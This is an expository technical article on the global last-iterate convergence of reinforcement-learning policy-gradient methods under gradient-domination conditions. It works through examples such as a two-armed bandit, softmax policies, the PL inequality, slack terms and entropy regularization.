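# Global last-iterate convergence of policy-gradient methods under gradient domination, and what dimension-free rates mean

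## Policy gradient methods and what it means for them to converge

Policy gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program picks its actions using a rule called a policy, which has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts these parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Engineers use such methods to control robots, and Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, trace PPO and GRPO, two algorithms used to train large language models, back to the same procedure.

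Policy gradient updates may not end at a good policy, because expected reward is usually a non-concave function of the parameters and gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum. The main condition used to rule this out is gradient domination, an inequality that bounds the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable in terms of the size of the gradient at that policy. Where it holds, one can prove that the last policy of a training run approaches the best one. In some cases the proven rate has no explicit dependence on the number of states or actions, and the literature calls such rates dimension-free.

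### States, actions and a two-armed example

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, an agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy with parameters θ assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Its return, J(θ), is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps into the future multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1−γ) is a rough horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The gap J* − J(θ) measures how far the policy falls short of J*, the best return in the policy class.

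Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q in that state over actions drawn from the policy, so it is positive when a is better than the policy's average action in s.

A slot machine with two arms is about the smallest example that shows the difficulties. There is one state and the agent pulls once. Arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 pays nothing. The policy has one parameter per arm and pulls arm 1 with softmax probability p = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)). The expected return is p and its optimal value J* is 1, so the gap is 1 − p. The advantage of arm 1 is 1 − p and that of arm 2 is −p. No finite parameters make p exactly 1, so the policy approaches the optimum only as θ₁ − θ₂ goes to infinity, which causes difficulties later.

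### Computing the gradient, and estimating it

Gradient ascent applies the update θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η∇J(θₖ), where η is the step size. The policy gradient theorem supplies the gradient. In the form that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use for softmax and similar policies, it reads

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ],

where the action a comes from the policy and the state s from the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state. No derivative of the environment's transition probabilities appears, so an agent can follow the gradient without a model of its environment. Q can stand in for A, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions and subtracting something that depends only on the state changes nothing in expectation. The advantage often gives less noisy estimates, though, as Cen and Chi (2023),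 in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, remark.

For the slot machine, the formula gives p(1−p) for θ₁ and −p(1−p) for θ₂. If both parameters start at 0 and η = 0.4, one update moves them to 0.1 and −0.1 and raises p from 0.50 to 0.55.

An agent that does not know Q has to estimate the gradient from trajectories, that is, from recorded runs of states, actions and rewards. The usual estimator is GPOMDP, which Baxter and Bartlett published in 2001. For one trajectory it is

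g = Σₜ [ ∇ log π(a₀|s₀) + … + ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] · γᵗ rₜ,

so each reward reinforces the actions that came before it and none that came after. The agent averages g over a batch of N trajectories. Cutting off an infinite sum would bias the estimate, and Cesani and colleagues avoid this by ending each trajectory with probability 1 − γ after every step and dropping the factor γᵗ. The chance that a trajectory is still running after t steps is then γᵗ, which does the discounting, and the average length is 1/(1−γ) steps.

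Such an estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. On the slot machine, a pull of arm 1 gives g = (1−p, −(1−p)), and a pull of arm 2 gives zero. The standard deviation of g equals the length of the true gradient at p = 0.5 and is more than seven times that length at p = 0.018. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the policy rarely pulls the good arm and most needs to change. The gradient variance, V, is an upper bound on the variance of g that holds for every θ, and averaging over a batch of N trajectories reduces the bound to V/N.

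The other constant that every convergence proof needs is the smoothness constant L, which bounds how fast the gradient changes: ‖∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖. With a step size η of at most 1/L, an exact gradient step raises the return by at least (η/2)‖∇J(θ)‖². *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that L = 5/2 is enough for softmax bandits with any number of arms and rewards between 0 and 1. In general, both L and the variance bound V grow with the horizon. If no reward exceeds R in size and ‖∇ log π‖ never exceeds C, Cesani and colleagues show that V = 4R²C²/(1−γ)³ and that L grows as 1/(1−γ)². Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the smoothness bound by 100 and the variance bound by 1,000.

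GPOMDP relies on randomness in the actions, which the policy adds at every step. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) instead randomizes the policy's parameters. At the start of each trajectory, it draws θ from a distribution called the hyperpolicy, which has density ν and its own parameters ρ. The policy with parameters θ, which may be deterministic, then acts for the whole trajectory. The gradient estimate from one trajectory is ∇ log ν(θ) times the trajectory's total discounted reward, where the gradient is with respect to ρ. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes both methods in one framework. Its bound for noise in the actions grows with the dimension of the action space and has an extra factor 1/(1−γ), while its bound for noise in the parameters grows with the number of parameters.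 PGPE thus looks better suited to long tasks with small policies.

### Uphill to the wrong place

Smoothness alone guarantees that the run approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The gains from successive exact steps cannot add up to more than J* − J(θ₀), so at least one of the first T policies has a squared gradient norm of at most 2(J* − J(θ₀))/(ηT), and the gradient shrinks towards zero. If J were concave, every stationary point would be a global maximum and there would be little left to prove.

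J is not concave, even for the slot machine. Its return depends only on the difference θ₁ − θ₂, along an S-shaped curve that bends upwards on the left and downwards on the right. The policy is nearly perfect at a difference of 4, where the gap is 0.018, and nearly as bad as possible at −4, where the gap is 0.982. The gradient has the same length at both points, about 0.025, so its length alone does not determine which end of the curve the policy is on.

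Softmax is only part of the reason the return is not concave. Probabilities also multiply along a trajectory, and products are not generally concave. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the agent must choose correctly twice in a row to earn a reward of 1. A policy that gets each choice right with probability 3/4 earns 9/16 on average, and one that does so with probability 1/4 earns 1/16. The policy halfway between them gets each choice right half the time and earns 1/4. If the return were concave, this policy would earn at least the average of the other two returns, 5/16.

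Policy gradient can also converge to a suboptimal policy. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. The policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. When γ is above 1/2, the best policy is θ = 1, which the policy class contains. The long-run cost per step is 1 + 2θ − 3θ², which rises until θ = 1/3 and then falls to zero at θ = 1. When γ is close to 1, a run that starts below about 1/3 therefore converges to θ = 0 and stays there, with a cost of 1 per step. More trajectories or a better estimator would not help, because even exact gradient steps move θ away from 1.

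A run can also stall where there is no local maximum. Agarwal and colleagues consider a corridor of H + 2 states with one reward at the far end, where one of four actions leads forward and the other three lead back. For long corridors, any policy that steps forward with probability below 1/4 has a gradient smaller than (1/3)^(H/4), although its gap is about H/8 or more. At H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹ and the gap is at least 75. An agent estimating the gradient from samples would get exactly zero, since in practice none of its trajectories would reach the reward.

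### Counting updates and counting trajectories

Results on the speed of convergence come in two currencies. Iteration complexity is the number of updates needed to bring the gap below some ε when the gradient is exact. For a softmax bandit with K arms that starts from equal probabilities, Mei and colleagues proved that the gap after t updates is at most 5K²/t. With two arms that is 20/t, which guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 2,000 updates. (On the slot machine above, about 135 are enough. Worst-case bounds are often this loose.)

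Sample complexity is the number of trajectories needed to bring the expected gap below ε, which equals the batch size times the number of updates. This is the figure that matters to anyone who pays for data, and it can be very large even when the method needs few updates with exact gradients. The number of environment steps is larger still, since at γ = 0.99 a million trajectories amount to about a hundred million steps.

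With exact gradients and a small enough step size, the return never falls, so the last policy is also the best so far. When gradients are estimated from samples, the return can rise and fall during a run, so "the gap after K updates" could mean the gap of the last policy or of the best policy so far.

### Which policy the guarantee is about

Take a made-up run of five policies with gaps of 0.50, 0.20, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.30.

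An average-iterate guarantee bounds the mean of these gaps, 0.22. It is often the easiest guarantee to prove. In convex optimisation it is also easy to use, because the average of the points is at least as good as the average of their values. That step fails here, as the halfway policy in the two-choice example shows. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) also notes that a small average gap does not guarantee a small gap for any particular policy. A mixture policy, which picks one of the five policies at random and follows it for a whole trajectory, does achieve the average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy of the run. Ten thousand networks with ten million weights each would take up 400 gigabytes in total. The guarantee also holds only on average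 over the draw, and in the example one deployment in five gets the policy with a gap of 0.50.

A best-iterate guarantee bounds the smallest gap in the run, here 0.04. Agarwal and colleagues prove one for projected gradient ascent. They do not regard it as a serious limitation, since the trajectories that an agent collects to estimate gradients can also be used to estimate returns. However, the agent's user still has to find the best policy. If each trajectory earns either 0 or 1 and a perfect policy always earns 1, distinguishing the third policy from the fourth at two standard errors takes roughly 950 trajectories of each. Picking the fourth by mistake would reduce the return only slightly, but the search has to cover the whole run.

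A last-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of the final policy, 0.30 in this run. Montenegro and colleagues write it as J* − E[J(θ_K)] ≤ ε, where θ_K holds the parameters at the end of training and the expectation is over the randomness of training. Practitioners care about this guarantee because they normally deploy the final policy, but it is harder to obtain. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) notes that even for convex problems, the last point of stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size is worse than the average by a factor of log T after T steps, though modified step sizes remove this factor. In problems with constraints, the last policy may oscillate while the average converges. A last-iterate guarantee also does not replace testing. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* points out that averaging over the run gives a more precise estimate of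 the average gap but does not help measure one particular policy.

Even if the expected gap goes to zero, individual runs may not converge. Suppose that at update k the gap is 1 with probability 1/k, independently of the past, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap is 1/k, which goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the gap returns to 1 infinitely often in almost every run. Almost-sure convergence rules this out because it requires the gap along a run to go to zero with probability one. For objectives that satisfy gradient domination everywhere, Weissmann, Klein and colleagues (2024) proved in *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* that the last iterate of stochastic gradient descent converges almost surely, at a rate arbitrarily close to the one that holds in expectation. For convex objectives,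 *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds. The update from which an almost-sure rate applies can differ from run to run, so a bound in expectation is usually more useful to someone who must stop after a fixed number of updates.

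## What gradient domination says

On the slot machine, a short gradient could go with a large gap. Gradient domination limits how large that gap can be. It requires constants χ, ψ and β for which every θ satisfies

J* − J(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J(θ)‖^ψ + β.

The left side is the gap. On the right, ‖∇J(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient and the exponent ψ lies between 1 and 2. The domination constant χ multiplies the gradient term, so a larger χ gives a weaker bound. The slack β ≥ 0 is the largest gap the inequality allows when the gradient is zero. If β = 0, every point with zero gradient has zero gap, so there are no suboptimal local maxima, saddle points or plateaus. With χ = 10, ψ = 1 and β = 0, a policy whose gradient has length 0.01 is within 0.1 of the best return.

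The inequality also gives a lower bound on the length of the gradient. With no slack, that length is at least (gap/χ)^(1/ψ), so the gradient is nonzero at every suboptimal policy, but the bound weakens as χ grows. In the corridor of the previous section, the gradient was below 10⁻⁷¹ where the gap was at least 75. With ψ = 1 and no slack, χ would have to exceed 7 × 10⁷² for the inequality to hold, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

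### The exponent

With ψ = 1, the gap is at most χ times the length of the gradient. Concave functions satisfy this on any bounded region because they lie below their tangent planes. If θ* is a maximizer, then J* ≤ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ* − θ⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This inner product is at most ‖∇J(θ)‖ times the distance from θ to θ*, so χ = D works if no point of the region is further than D from θ*.

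With ψ = 2 and β = 0, the inequality is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Near the optimum it is the more demanding one, because squaring a short gradient makes it much shorter: with χ = 10, a gradient of length 0.01 now implies a gap of at most 0.001. Strongly concave functions satisfy it. Such a function lies below a downward parabola at every point,

J(θ′) ≤ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ − (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

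for some μ > 0. The right side is largest at θ′ = θ + ∇J(θ)/μ, where it equals J(θ) + ‖∇J(θ)‖²/(2μ). J* cannot exceed that value, so χ = 1/(2μ).

Exponents between 1 and 2 describe optima flatter than a parabola. For example, if J(θ) = −|θ|^m with one parameter, the gap is |θ|^m and the gradient has length m|θ|^(m−1). Eliminating θ shows that the gap equals (‖∇J‖/m)^(m/(m−1)), so ψ = m/(m−1), which is 2 for a parabola (m = 2), 4/3 for m = 4 and 10/9 for m = 10. Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions*, give the same formula near an optimum whose first nonzero Taylor term has order m.

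The slot machine is the limiting case, because its optimum lies at infinity. Near p = 1, the gap is 1 − p and the gradient's length is about √2(1 − p), so the two shrink in proportion and ψ = 1 fits. PL fails because it would need χ ≥ 51 at a gap of 0.01 and χ ≥ 501 at a gap of 0.001, and no finite χ works as the gap approaches zero.

The exponent ψ cannot exceed 2 near the maximum of a smooth function. An exact gradient step of size 1/L increases J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), and no step can increase J by more than the gap, so the gap is at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). An upper bound with ψ > 2 would fall below this as the gradient goes to zero. Within the allowed range, a higher exponent implies the lower ones wherever the gradient is bounded. For example, if ‖∇J‖ ≤ G, then PL with constant χ implies the ψ = 1 condition with constant χG.

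### From 1963 to the present name

Polyak published the case ψ = 2 in 1963 as a condition under which gradient descent converges linearly, meaning that each step shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor. In the same year, Łojasiewicz proved that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near any critical point, possibly with another exponent. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt introduced the joint name in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016). They had called the condition "strong invexity" until they found that the phrase already had another meaning (*The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, 2026).

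Łojasiewicz's theorem compares a function with its value at a nearby critical point, whereas gradient domination compares it with J*. An analytic function satisfies Łojasiewicz's inequality even near a suboptimal local maximum, so the analyticity of many neural-network policies does not prevent policy gradient from converging to one.

### A return that is dominated but not concave

The standard example of a function that satisfies gradient domination without being convex is x² + 3 sin²(x), which Karimi and colleagues used in 2016. Negating it gives the return J(θ) = −θ² − 3 sin²(θ), which has its maximum J* = 0 at θ = 0. This return is not concave. If it were, its value at π/2 would be at least the average of its values at 0 and π, which are 0 and about −9.9. That average is about −4.9, but J(π/2) is about −5.5.

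The slope is −(2θ + 3 sin 2θ). It can be zero away from θ = 0 only if sin 2θ has the opposite sign to 2θ and |2θ| ≤ 3. But the sine has the same sign as its argument up to π, so θ = 0 is the only stationary point. The ratio of the gap to the squared slope is largest near θ = 2.2, where the slope is about 1.5 in size and the gap is 6.8, so the smallest valid χ is about 2.85. Published constants can be larger than this and still be valid. Karimi and colleagues state the condition with μ = 1/32, or χ = 16, and a solution sheet from the University of Mannheim uses μ = 1/6, or χ = 3, estimated from a plot.

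Unlike strong concavity, PL allows more than one maximizer. For example, J(θ) = −(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² satisfies PL with χ = 1/8, and every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 is optimal. This matters for policies because different parameters often give the same policy. In the slot machine example, adding the same number to both parameters leaves the policy unchanged.

Gradient domination does not require concavity, but it is hard to check. A sum of concave functions is also concave, whereas Karimi and colleagues note in their retrospective that a sum of two PL functions need not be PL. For instance, suppose we add to the example above a copy of itself shifted by π. At θ = π/2 the two slopes are −π and π, so the gradient of the sum is zero, but the total return there is −10.9, which is lower than the −9.9 at θ = 0. The sum therefore has a stationary point that is not a global maximum, which the PL condition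 rules out. Adding a second reward term to a task that satisfies the condition may produce a task that does not.

### Slack

Gradient domination is called weak when β may be positive. Stationary points, including local optima, can then have returns up to β below the best return, whereas they must all be optimal when β is zero.

How large must β be? Consider a return with one parameter and two peaks,

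g(x) = −12x⁴ + 2x³ + 6x² − 1.5x.

The higher peak is at x = −1/2, with value 1.25, and the lower is at x = 1/2, with value 0.25. With β = 0, the inequality fails for every χ, because at the lower peak the gradient is zero and the gap is 1. It also fails with β = 1, because the gradient vanishes at the bottom of the valley between the peaks, at x = 1/8, where the gap is 1.34. On the interval from −1 to 1, the inequality holds with ψ = 1, χ = 0.2 and β = 1.35. With several parameters, the pass between two peaks is usually a stationary point too. The slack β must be at least as large as the gap at every stationary point, including those where a run would never settle.

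Sampling more trajectories does not reduce β, which in reinforcement learning usually represents an approximation error of the policy class. The smaller this error, the more useful the guarantee. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimality gap never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the inequality holds for any policy class when β = 1/(1−γ).

### A constant that depends on the policy

On the slot machine, the plain inequality fails for every finite χ. The gradient has length √2·p(1−p), so the gap equals that length divided by √2·p. The factor 1/(√2·p) is 1.4 at p = 0.5 and 39 at p = 0.018, and it grows without limit as p goes to zero. What holds instead is a non-uniform version, in which χ is a function of θ:

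J* − J(θ) ≤ χ(θ)‖∇J(θ)‖^ψ + β.

Mei and colleagues proved an inequality of this kind for softmax policies with one parameter per state and action. If χ(θ) is finite everywhere and β = 0, every stationary point is still optimal. But the gradient can become tiny while the gap stays large, so a convergence proof must also show that the iterates avoid regions where χ(θ) is large.

With exact gradients, the constant is often easy to bound. Exact ascent with a small enough step never lowers p on the slot machine, so a run that starts at p = 0.5 has χ(θ) ≤ 1.42 throughout. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar argument for steering a linear system along a reference path. The constant in its inequality varies with the controller but has an upper bound on a closed and bounded set of controllers. Sampled gradients can lower p, in which case the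 argument no longer holds.

We can avoid this problem by requiring the inequality only where the objective is close to its maximum. Wherever the slot machine's gap is at most 1/2, p is at least 1/2 and χ = 1.42 is valid. Weissmann and colleagues show that the non-uniform inequality for softmax policies implies such a local version in general. Looking for a better uniform constant would not help, because Masiha and colleagues prove that a smooth function on an unbounded parameter space can satisfy the inequality with ψ < 2, β = 0 and a single χ only if the function is constant.

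### When the parameters are confined to a set

Some parameters have to stay inside a set. If they are the action probabilities themselves, for example, they must be nonnegative and sum to one. Projected gradient ascent takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point of the set:

θ⁺ = proj(θ + η∇J(θ)).

The projection may cut the step short, as *Convex Optimization* (2014) points out, and then the length of the gradient no longer measures progress. For J(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 everywhere, including at the optimum x = 1, where the method cannot move. The gradient mapping replaces it:

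G(θ) = (θ⁺ − θ)/η.

The gradient mapping is the step the method takes, divided by the step size. Without constraints, it equals the gradient. When the parameters are constrained to a convex set, it is zero exactly where no small move within the set improves the return to first order.

A plain gradient inequality can hold and mean nothing in this setting. Add a second parameter y to the two-peaked function g and let

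J(x, y) = y + g(x), with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1.

The function y + g(x) is the return of a one-step task in which the policy takes the action (x, y). Its gradient is (g′(x), 1), which has length at least 1 everywhere. The largest gap on the rectangle is 8.75, at the corner (−1, 0). The plain inequality therefore holds with χ = 8.75, β = 0 and any ψ. On an unconstrained space, this would rule out every suboptimal stationary point.

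Projected ascent with exact gradients and a step size of at most 1/L = 1/144 raises the second parameter to 1 and keeps it there. If the first parameter starts to the right of the valley at x = 1/8, it follows the slope of g to the lower peak, and the run ends at (1/2, 1) with a gap of 1. These starting points make up 7/16 of the rectangle. The gradient at (1/2, 1) is (0, 1), so the plain inequality correctly gives 1 ≤ 8.75. The gradient mapping there is zero, so an inequality with ‖G‖ in place of ‖∇J‖ would require 1 ≤ 0 and fails for every χ, as it should.

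Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, states the version that projected methods need. For step size 1/L, it is

J* − J(θ⁺) ≤ χ‖G(θ)‖,

which has ψ = 1 and no slack. The gap on the left is the gap after the step, because the length of a step bounds what a further move could gain: from θ⁺, no move inside the set gains more than 2D‖G(θ)‖ to first order, where D is the diameter of the set. Xiao combines this with a variational inequality due to Agarwal and colleagues, which bounds the gap by a constant c times the largest first-order gain available inside the set. The result is χ = 2cD. For policies that list a probability for every state and action, D is √(2|S|), where |S| is the number of states, so the number of states enters χ through the geometry of the set.

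*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) does not make this switch. It combines projected updates with an inequality on the plain gradient. This causes no problem if the projection never changes a step. When it does, projected ascent can stop short of the maximum. On the two-peak function, which satisfies the paper's inequality, it stops at a gap of 1.

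### Reading the constants in other papers

Papers put the constant on either side of the inequality. The constrained-learning paper just mentioned is a good one to translate, since it does both. It minimizes a cost function 𝓛 that combines the expected cost with penalties for breaking constraints, and assumes

‖∇𝓛‖^ψ ≥ α₁ · gap − β₁.

Adding β₁ to both sides and dividing by α₁ gives

gap ≤ (1/α₁)‖∇𝓛‖^ψ + β₁/α₁.

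So χ = 1/α₁, and the slack is β₁/α₁ rather than β₁. With α₁ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.05, χ is 10 and the slack is 0.5, ten times the printed β₁. This matches the paper's convergence theorem, which leaves an error of β₁/α₁.

A remark in the same paper gives α₁ = G/μ_F for a class of policies, where G bounds ‖∇ log π‖ and μ_F measures how strongly the parameters affect the actions. With the inequality as printed, χ would be μ_F/G, so policies whose parameters hardly affect their actions would have the best constant. The values in the remark fit the form with the constant on the gradient's side, where χ = G/μ_F.

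The table translates the versions met so far.

| Source | Inequality as printed | ψ | χ | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ · gap | 2 | 1/(2μ) | 0 |
| Masiha and colleagues | gap ≤ τ‖∇f‖^α | α | τ | 0 |
| Weissmann and colleagues | ‖∇f‖ ≥ c · gap^β | 1/β | c^(−1/β) | 0 |
| Xiao | ‖G‖ ≥ √(2ω) · gap after the step | 1 | 1/√(2ω) | 0 |
| Montenegro and colleagues, constrained problems | ‖∇𝓛‖^ψ ≥ α₁ · gap − β₁ | ψ | 1/α₁ | β₁/α₁ |

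Symbols and terms vary between papers. In the PL condition a large μ is good, but in the paper on linear quadratic tracking μ multiplies the gradient, so a large μ is bad. In the work of Weissmann and colleagues, β is an exponent and "weak" means ψ < 2, while in Xiao's paper "weak" means ψ = 1. Neither definition of "weak" includes slack.

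## Which policies and problems satisfy gradient domination

Nearly every proof of gradient domination in reinforcement learning starts from one identity, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It compares two policies by running one of them and scoring its actions with the advantage function of the other. For policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E′[ A(s, a) ],

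where A is the advantage function of π and E′ averages over the states and actions of π′, with weight proportional to γᵗ on step t.

The proof sums γᵗ(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) over a trajectory generated by π′, where V(s) is the expected discounted reward of π from state s. The V terms telescope, leaving the discounted reward of π′ minus V(s₀), whose expectation is J(π′) − J(π). Given the state and action at step t, the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is A(sₜ, aₜ).

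If π′ is an optimal policy, the left side is the gap, so the gap is an average of advantages over the states that the optimal policy visits. The gradient instead averages over the states that the current policy visits, and many of the constants below come from passing from one average to the other.

### Tables of action probabilities

Suppose the parameters are the action probabilities π(a|s). Let d(s) be the discounted frequency with which the current policy visits state s, scaled so that the frequencies sum to one, and let d*(s) be the same frequency under an optimal policy. The derivative of J with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q(s, a)/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues use this derivative to prove gradient domination in a few lines.

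No action in a state has a higher advantage than the best one, so the performance difference lemma gives

gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · maxₐ A(s, a).

Multiply and divide each term by d(s), and pull out the largest ratio:

gap ≤ maxₛ d*(s)/d(s) · 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · maxₐ A(s, a).

This step requires maxₐ A(s, a) to be nonnegative in every state, which holds because the policy's own average advantage in each state is zero. The remaining sum, with its factor 1/(1−γ), equals the largest possible first-order gain, which is the maximum of ⟨π̄ − π, ∇J(π)⟩ over all policies π̄. A policy that takes an action with the largest advantage in each state attains this maximum.

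The ratio still depends on the current policy. Let μ(s) be the probability that a training trajectory starts in s. The first step alone contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to d(s), so d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s) for every policy, and

gap ≤ M/(1−γ) · max ⟨π̄ − π, ∇J(π)⟩, with M = maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s).

M is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Xiao's argument from the previous section then gives ψ = 1, zero slack, and χ = 2√(2|S|) · M/(1−γ) for the gradient mapping. If training starts from each state with equal probability, M is at most |S|. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, χ can be as large as about 28,000.

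Training can use different start states from those used to evaluate the policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove the inequality with the optimality gap measured from one start distribution and the gradient taken from another. This works because a single policy is optimal from every start state. A simulator that can start anywhere is therefore useful even if the deployed system always starts in the same place.

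M is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state in which training never starts, as in the corridor of the first section, where every trajectory starts at one end. The ratio d*(s)/d(s) stays finite there, but it is at least of order 4^H for a policy that steps forward with probability below 1/4. Some coefficient of this kind is unavoidable, since a policy that never reaches any reward has a zero gradient however large its optimality gap is.

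### Classes closed under policy improvement

A policy table with one entry per state and action is too large for most problems. Bhandari and Russo study what a smaller policy class needs to satisfy gradient domination. Their answer uses policy iteration, the classical algorithm that repeatedly replaces a policy with one that picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state. A class is closed under policy improvement if applying this step to any policy in the class yields another policy in the class.

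The other condition is that a one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points. In this problem, the current policy π_θ is fixed and new parameters θ′ are chosen to maximize the average of Q(s, a) over the states that π_θ visits, where π_θ′ picks the action a and π_θ takes over afterwards. At θ′ = θ, the gradient of this objective is the policy gradient, so a stationary point of J is also a stationary point of the one-step problem. If θ is such a point, the condition implies that no policy in the class improves on π_θ for one step. Closure extends this to policies outside the class. A policy that no one-step change can improve is optimal, provided that the starting states used in training cover the states an optimal policy visits.

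When the policy is a table of probabilities, the one-step problem is linear, so both conditions hold. Optimal stopping is a more interesting example. A seller receives a random offer in each period and either accepts it, which ends the process, or waits. The policy sets one price threshold for each market condition. The improvement step produces a policy that accepts an offer exactly when it exceeds the expected value of waiting, which is also a threshold policy.

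Gradient domination carries over from the one-step problem to the return. If the one-step problem satisfies it with constant χ₁, the return satisfies it with

χ = κχ₁/(1−γ),

where κ is a coverage coefficient that never exceeds M. Bhandari and Russo's theorem prints the factor upside down, as (1−γ)/κ, which would make poor coverage an advantage. Their proof gives κ/(1−γ). The formula applies to a return multiplied by 1−γ, as in their paper. For the unscaled J, the factor 1/(1−γ) remains when ψ = 1 and cancels when ψ = 2.

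In the stopping problem, the one-step constant is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability density of an offer. It is 1 if offers are uniform and 10 if the most likely offer is ten times as likely as the least likely. The coefficient κ is at most 1 if training starts from the long-run distribution of market conditions. A simulator can sample from that distribution by running the market without selling.

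Closure can also hold approximately. If the best one-step improvement within the class is at most ε smaller than the best improvement by any policy, then every stationary point has a gap of at most κε/(1−γ). This is slack in the sense of the previous section, and it arises because the class cannot express the improvement indicated by the Q-function. This typically happens when a policy must use the same action probabilities for a whole group of states.

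Bhandari and Russo need weaker conditions when the horizon is finite and each stage has its own parameters. The class must contain an optimal policy, training must be able to start at any stage, and the one-step problem must be well behaved for the optimal Q-function. Their example is restocking a warehouse up to a target level in each period. The result describes only the stationary points and gives no value of χ.

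### Softmax tables

With one softmax parameter per state and action, the derivative of J with respect to θ(s, a) is d(s)π(a|s)A(s, a)/(1−γ). The difficulty comes from the additional factor π(a|s), which makes the derivative close to zero for a very good action that the policy almost never takes.

The same argument as before still yields an inequality. Let a*(s) be the optimal action in state s. The gap is the sum of d*(s)A(s, a*(s))/(1−γ) over states, and each term equals the derivative for θ(s, a*(s)) times d*(s)/d(s), divided by π(a*(s)|s). Pull out the worst ratio and the smallest probability. What remains is at most the sum of the sizes of |S| entries of the gradient, which cannot exceed √|S| · ‖∇J(θ)‖. The result is the inequality that Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2020:

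J* − J(θ) ≤ √|S| · maxₛ d*(s)/d(s) · 1/minₛ π(a*(s)|s) · ‖∇J(θ)‖.

Here ψ = 1 and β = 0, but χ depends on θ. With a single state, χ = 1/π(a*), which is 1/p on the slot machine. The exact factor there is 1/(√2·p). The proof's factor is √2 times larger because it uses only one of the gradient's two coordinates, which are equal in magnitude.

The minimum runs over states, so χ(θ) is large if the policy rarely picks the right action in even one state. If a policy picks the right action with probability 0.9 in 99 states and with probability 0.001 in the hundredth, χ(θ) is at least 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients still converges to the optimum if the starting distribution gives every state positive probability, but it can take exponentially many steps.

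### Entropy bonuses

A common remedy is to encourage randomness by adding τ times the entropy of the action distribution to the reward at every step, where τ > 0. The best policy for this regularized objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so its parameters are finite. On the slot machine with τ = 0.1, the optimum is at θ₁ − θ₂ = 10 instead of infinity.

For softmax tables, the 2020 paper proves an inequality with ψ = 2. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, restate it. In the notation used here, it has

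χ(θ) = C / (min π(a|s))²,

where the minimum now runs over all states and all actions, and C does not depend on θ. This is a PL condition whose constant varies with the policy. The bonus pushes up the probability of every action that is about to vanish, and along a path of exact gradients the smallest probability stays above some positive level. On such a path the regularized gap shrinks exponentially, whereas without the bonus it shrinks like 1/t.

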